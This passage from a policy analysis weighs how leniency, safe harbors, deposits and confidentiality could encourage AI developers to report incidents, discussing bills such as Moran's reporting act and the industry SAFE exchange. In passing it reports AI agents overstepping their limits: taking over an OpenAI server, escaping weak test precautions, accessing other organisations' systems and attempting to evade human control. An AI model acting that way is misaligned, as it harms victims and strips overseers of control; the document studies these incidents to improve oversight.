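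A government can't promise never to stop a dangerous model, but it could promise a fixed process, such as a short period of joint testing before any order. This might reduce what a developer expects to lose by reporting, without protecting a model that turned out to be dangerous.

Developers may also report because they want help. An AI company that finds that its model can break into power grids can't repair the grids by delaying the release. A government clearinghouse could receive such findings in confidence and pass them to the agencies responsible for each risk. Those agencies could then use the model to find and fix weak points before another country or a criminal group had a similar one. This help would give the developer a reason to report even without leniency, although it may be a weak reason for a company in a hurry to release.

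### What the proposals would change

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, comes closest of any bill to covering every row of the first table. It would give developers seven days to report attempts by a model to evade human control, thefts of model weights, and dangerous capabilities in hacking, weapons or automated AI research. Developers would also have to report close calls that only luck kept from becoming serious.

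In exchange, Moran's bill would protect the reports:

- Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case.
- Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.
- Public records laws would not apply.
- Governments could still use the information to respond to a danger, or to enforce the reporting duty itself.
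- The developer would remain liable for the underlying incident if the evidence came from somewhere else.

The protection for reports to the Commerce Department limits how governments can use a report, rather than reducing the penalty. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that companies would trust such promises, because an enforcer that knows about an offense knows where to look for other evidence. The protection would have meant little to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, since Hugging Face had its own evidence. It would have mattered more for an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, which the victim hadn't noticed. But it covers only the report and material prepared solely for it, so a developer's separate email to a victim could still be used in court.

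Kolt and colleagues propose a similar safe harbor that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary systems, they suggest removing the developer's name before sharing a report with other companies and independent experts, though trusted government bodies would still see the name. They acknowledge that readers can sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran. To address developers' fear that rivals will stay silent, they propose sharing information only with developers that contribute it.

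They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in installments as long as they take part in good faith. This works like a fine for staying silent, but it needs no new law. With $100 million at stake in the California example, the ceiling on R would rise from −$4.5 million to $45.5 million. The incentive shrinks as developers get their money back.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven design choices, including who receives the reports, whether reporting is mandatory, and whether reporters are anonymous, and compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It gives mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels different roles, which is consistent with the first table. A duty with penalties fits events that a law can define, and a voluntary channel can collect reports of other events.

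Industry has proposed its own voluntary channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says it would focus on learning rather than blame, and cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, leaks of confidential information and some close calls. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Members would have to report even if their agent had believed the target was simulated, as in Anthropic's first three incidents.

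Unlike aviation's regulator, SAFE cannot waive anyone's penalty, and it offers no formal legal protection. Members would have to keep records of the agent's instructions, actions and credentials, which would help investigators and anyone who later sued. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback. But many members are companies that use AI or could be harmed by it, so they gain from other companies' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had the most to report in 2026, are not members of the alliance behind the proposal, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

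Other proposals would change the cost of lawsuits. A 2025 Senate bill, described in The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, would shield developers that publish how their models work, unless they were reckless. The bill would reward documentation in advance but give no extra protection to a developer that admits a failure. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Easier lawsuits raise that cost, which discourages voluntary reports unless the law also limits damages for those who come forward, as Congress did for cartel members in 2004.

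Some proposals that mention antitrust have little to do with leniency. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers hesitate to let researchers discuss security problems with competitors because the law on cooperation between rivals is unclear. Bills introduced in both chambers on 23 July 2026, including AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), would clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier model risks. They would make it safer to talk to a rival but not reduce the penalty for anything a developer confessed. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because a mechanism designed for one may serve the other badly.

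Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed an agreement among the Forum's members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so the agreement is weak evidence that developers will report capabilities without a legal reward.

### Would developers test less?

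A developer can avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues accept that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious danger. If the danger exists and the developer releases the model without finding it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs the company $400 million. The expected loss from releasing the model untested is therefore $8 million. A $2 million test would find the danger and let the developer fix it, so testing saves money on average. Now suppose the developer must report any danger it finds, and reporting costs it $50 million in publicity and delay. This duty raises the average cost of testing by $10 million, to $12 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the developer skips the test.

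Testing becomes worthwhile again if the cost of a report falls below $30 million. Leniency can help if part of that cost is a fine, and confidentiality can help if most of it comes from publicity. The government could also require the test and punish developers that skip it. In this example, the average penalty would have to exceed $4 million for that to work, and the rule would need minimum standards for the test.

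Another remedy, which Arnold and Llerena cite from METR and other evaluators, is to collect reports at regular intervals instead of just before a release, when developers are under pressure to rush their assessments. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since selling a model requires knowing what it can do. Those reasons are probably weaker for dangers that customers will never see.

### A license to take risks

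If a developer expects forgiveness, it may spend less on preventing accidents. In the model by Admati and colleagues, this can happen when misconduct is profitable. Secure testing is slower and more expensive, so an AI developer may profit from the weak precautions that let an agent escape, though not from the escape itself. OpenAI's quick return to testing after agents took over its server in July may be an example.

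The best answer is to forgive less, for example by waiving the penalty for a late report while leaving the developer liable for the harm. Moran's bill takes roughly this approach, although it makes the harm harder to prove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for other rules. A government could also deny leniency to developers that acted recklessly or had already reported the same failure without fixing it, which would address the pattern at Southwest Airlines.

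Even if the fine for late reporting were waived, a developer would still have reason to fear that reporting would expose it to liability for harm. A developer whose agents caused $200 million in damage is unlikely to be swayed by the waiver of a $1 million fine.

### Trivial reports

An offer of leniency may also bring in mostly reports of minor problems, as EPA's audit policy did. Vague definitions could make this worse, because developers that fear punishment for not reporting may report everything, leaving agencies with too many reports to read.

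But reports of minor AI incidents may be more useful than reports of missing environmental forms. The improvised message board that an OpenAI team noticed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face might have looked trivial on its own. An agency that received several such reports from different companies could have seen a pattern that no single company could. The agency would need enough staff to read the reports and to keep inspecting the developers that sent them.

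### A race with no partner

Unlike a cartel member, a developer whose model misbehaves usually has no accomplice who might confess first. Its competitors may have had similar incidents, but they had no part in this one and hold no evidence about it.

Immunity for the first company to report a new type of failure would encourage developers to report quickly. After the first report, though, other developers would have less reason to come forward, even though a regulator would want to know how many models had the same flaw.

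Employees and evaluators are better substitutes for a partner. If a developer loses its credit once an evaluator reports an incident, it has to report first, much as a company now has to report within 120 days of an internal whistleblower's complaint. Contractors could also report. For example, the company that ran Anthropic's hacking tests could have discovered that its machines were connected to the internet and told the authorities. None of this works if the first person to report gets nothing and risks losing a job or a client, so rewards and protection for individuals may matter more than immunity for the company.

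### Secrecy and the people left out

Confidential reporting reduces the harm a developer suffers from publicity by keeping information from the public. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face breach, academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the most useful questions in public. Few of them could have done so if OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a state agency.

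A short delay before publication may be a reasonable compromise, since it gives victims and software makers time to repair weaknesses before criminals learn of them. But victims need to be told at once so that they can replace stolen credentials, and no discount for the developer should depend on withholding that information from them.

### Trusting the agency that receives the report

The developer must also believe that the government will keep its promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), one new Commerce Department official would make the rules, receive incident reports, and license the outside assessors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that violated the act's reporting rules, so a developer might be reporting to officials who could take it to court.

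In aviation, a separate agency holds safety reports. This arrangement would be harder to copy for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, because a government that learns a model can help build weapons has to be able to act on it. The government could let a separate body report the danger to it immediately but keep the developer's other admissions from regulators.

Political conflict adds to the risk. Anthropic had two disputes with the federal government in 2026: the Pentagon's ban in February and the suspension in June. A company in that position may doubt that officials will use a confidential report only for safety. A statute would protect it more firmly than a policy that prosecutors can rewrite, and Moran's bill would bind the states as well as federal agencies. The bill would not bind foreign regulators, so the developer facing a $1.5 billion European fine would still have to seek a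 separate promise from the EU.
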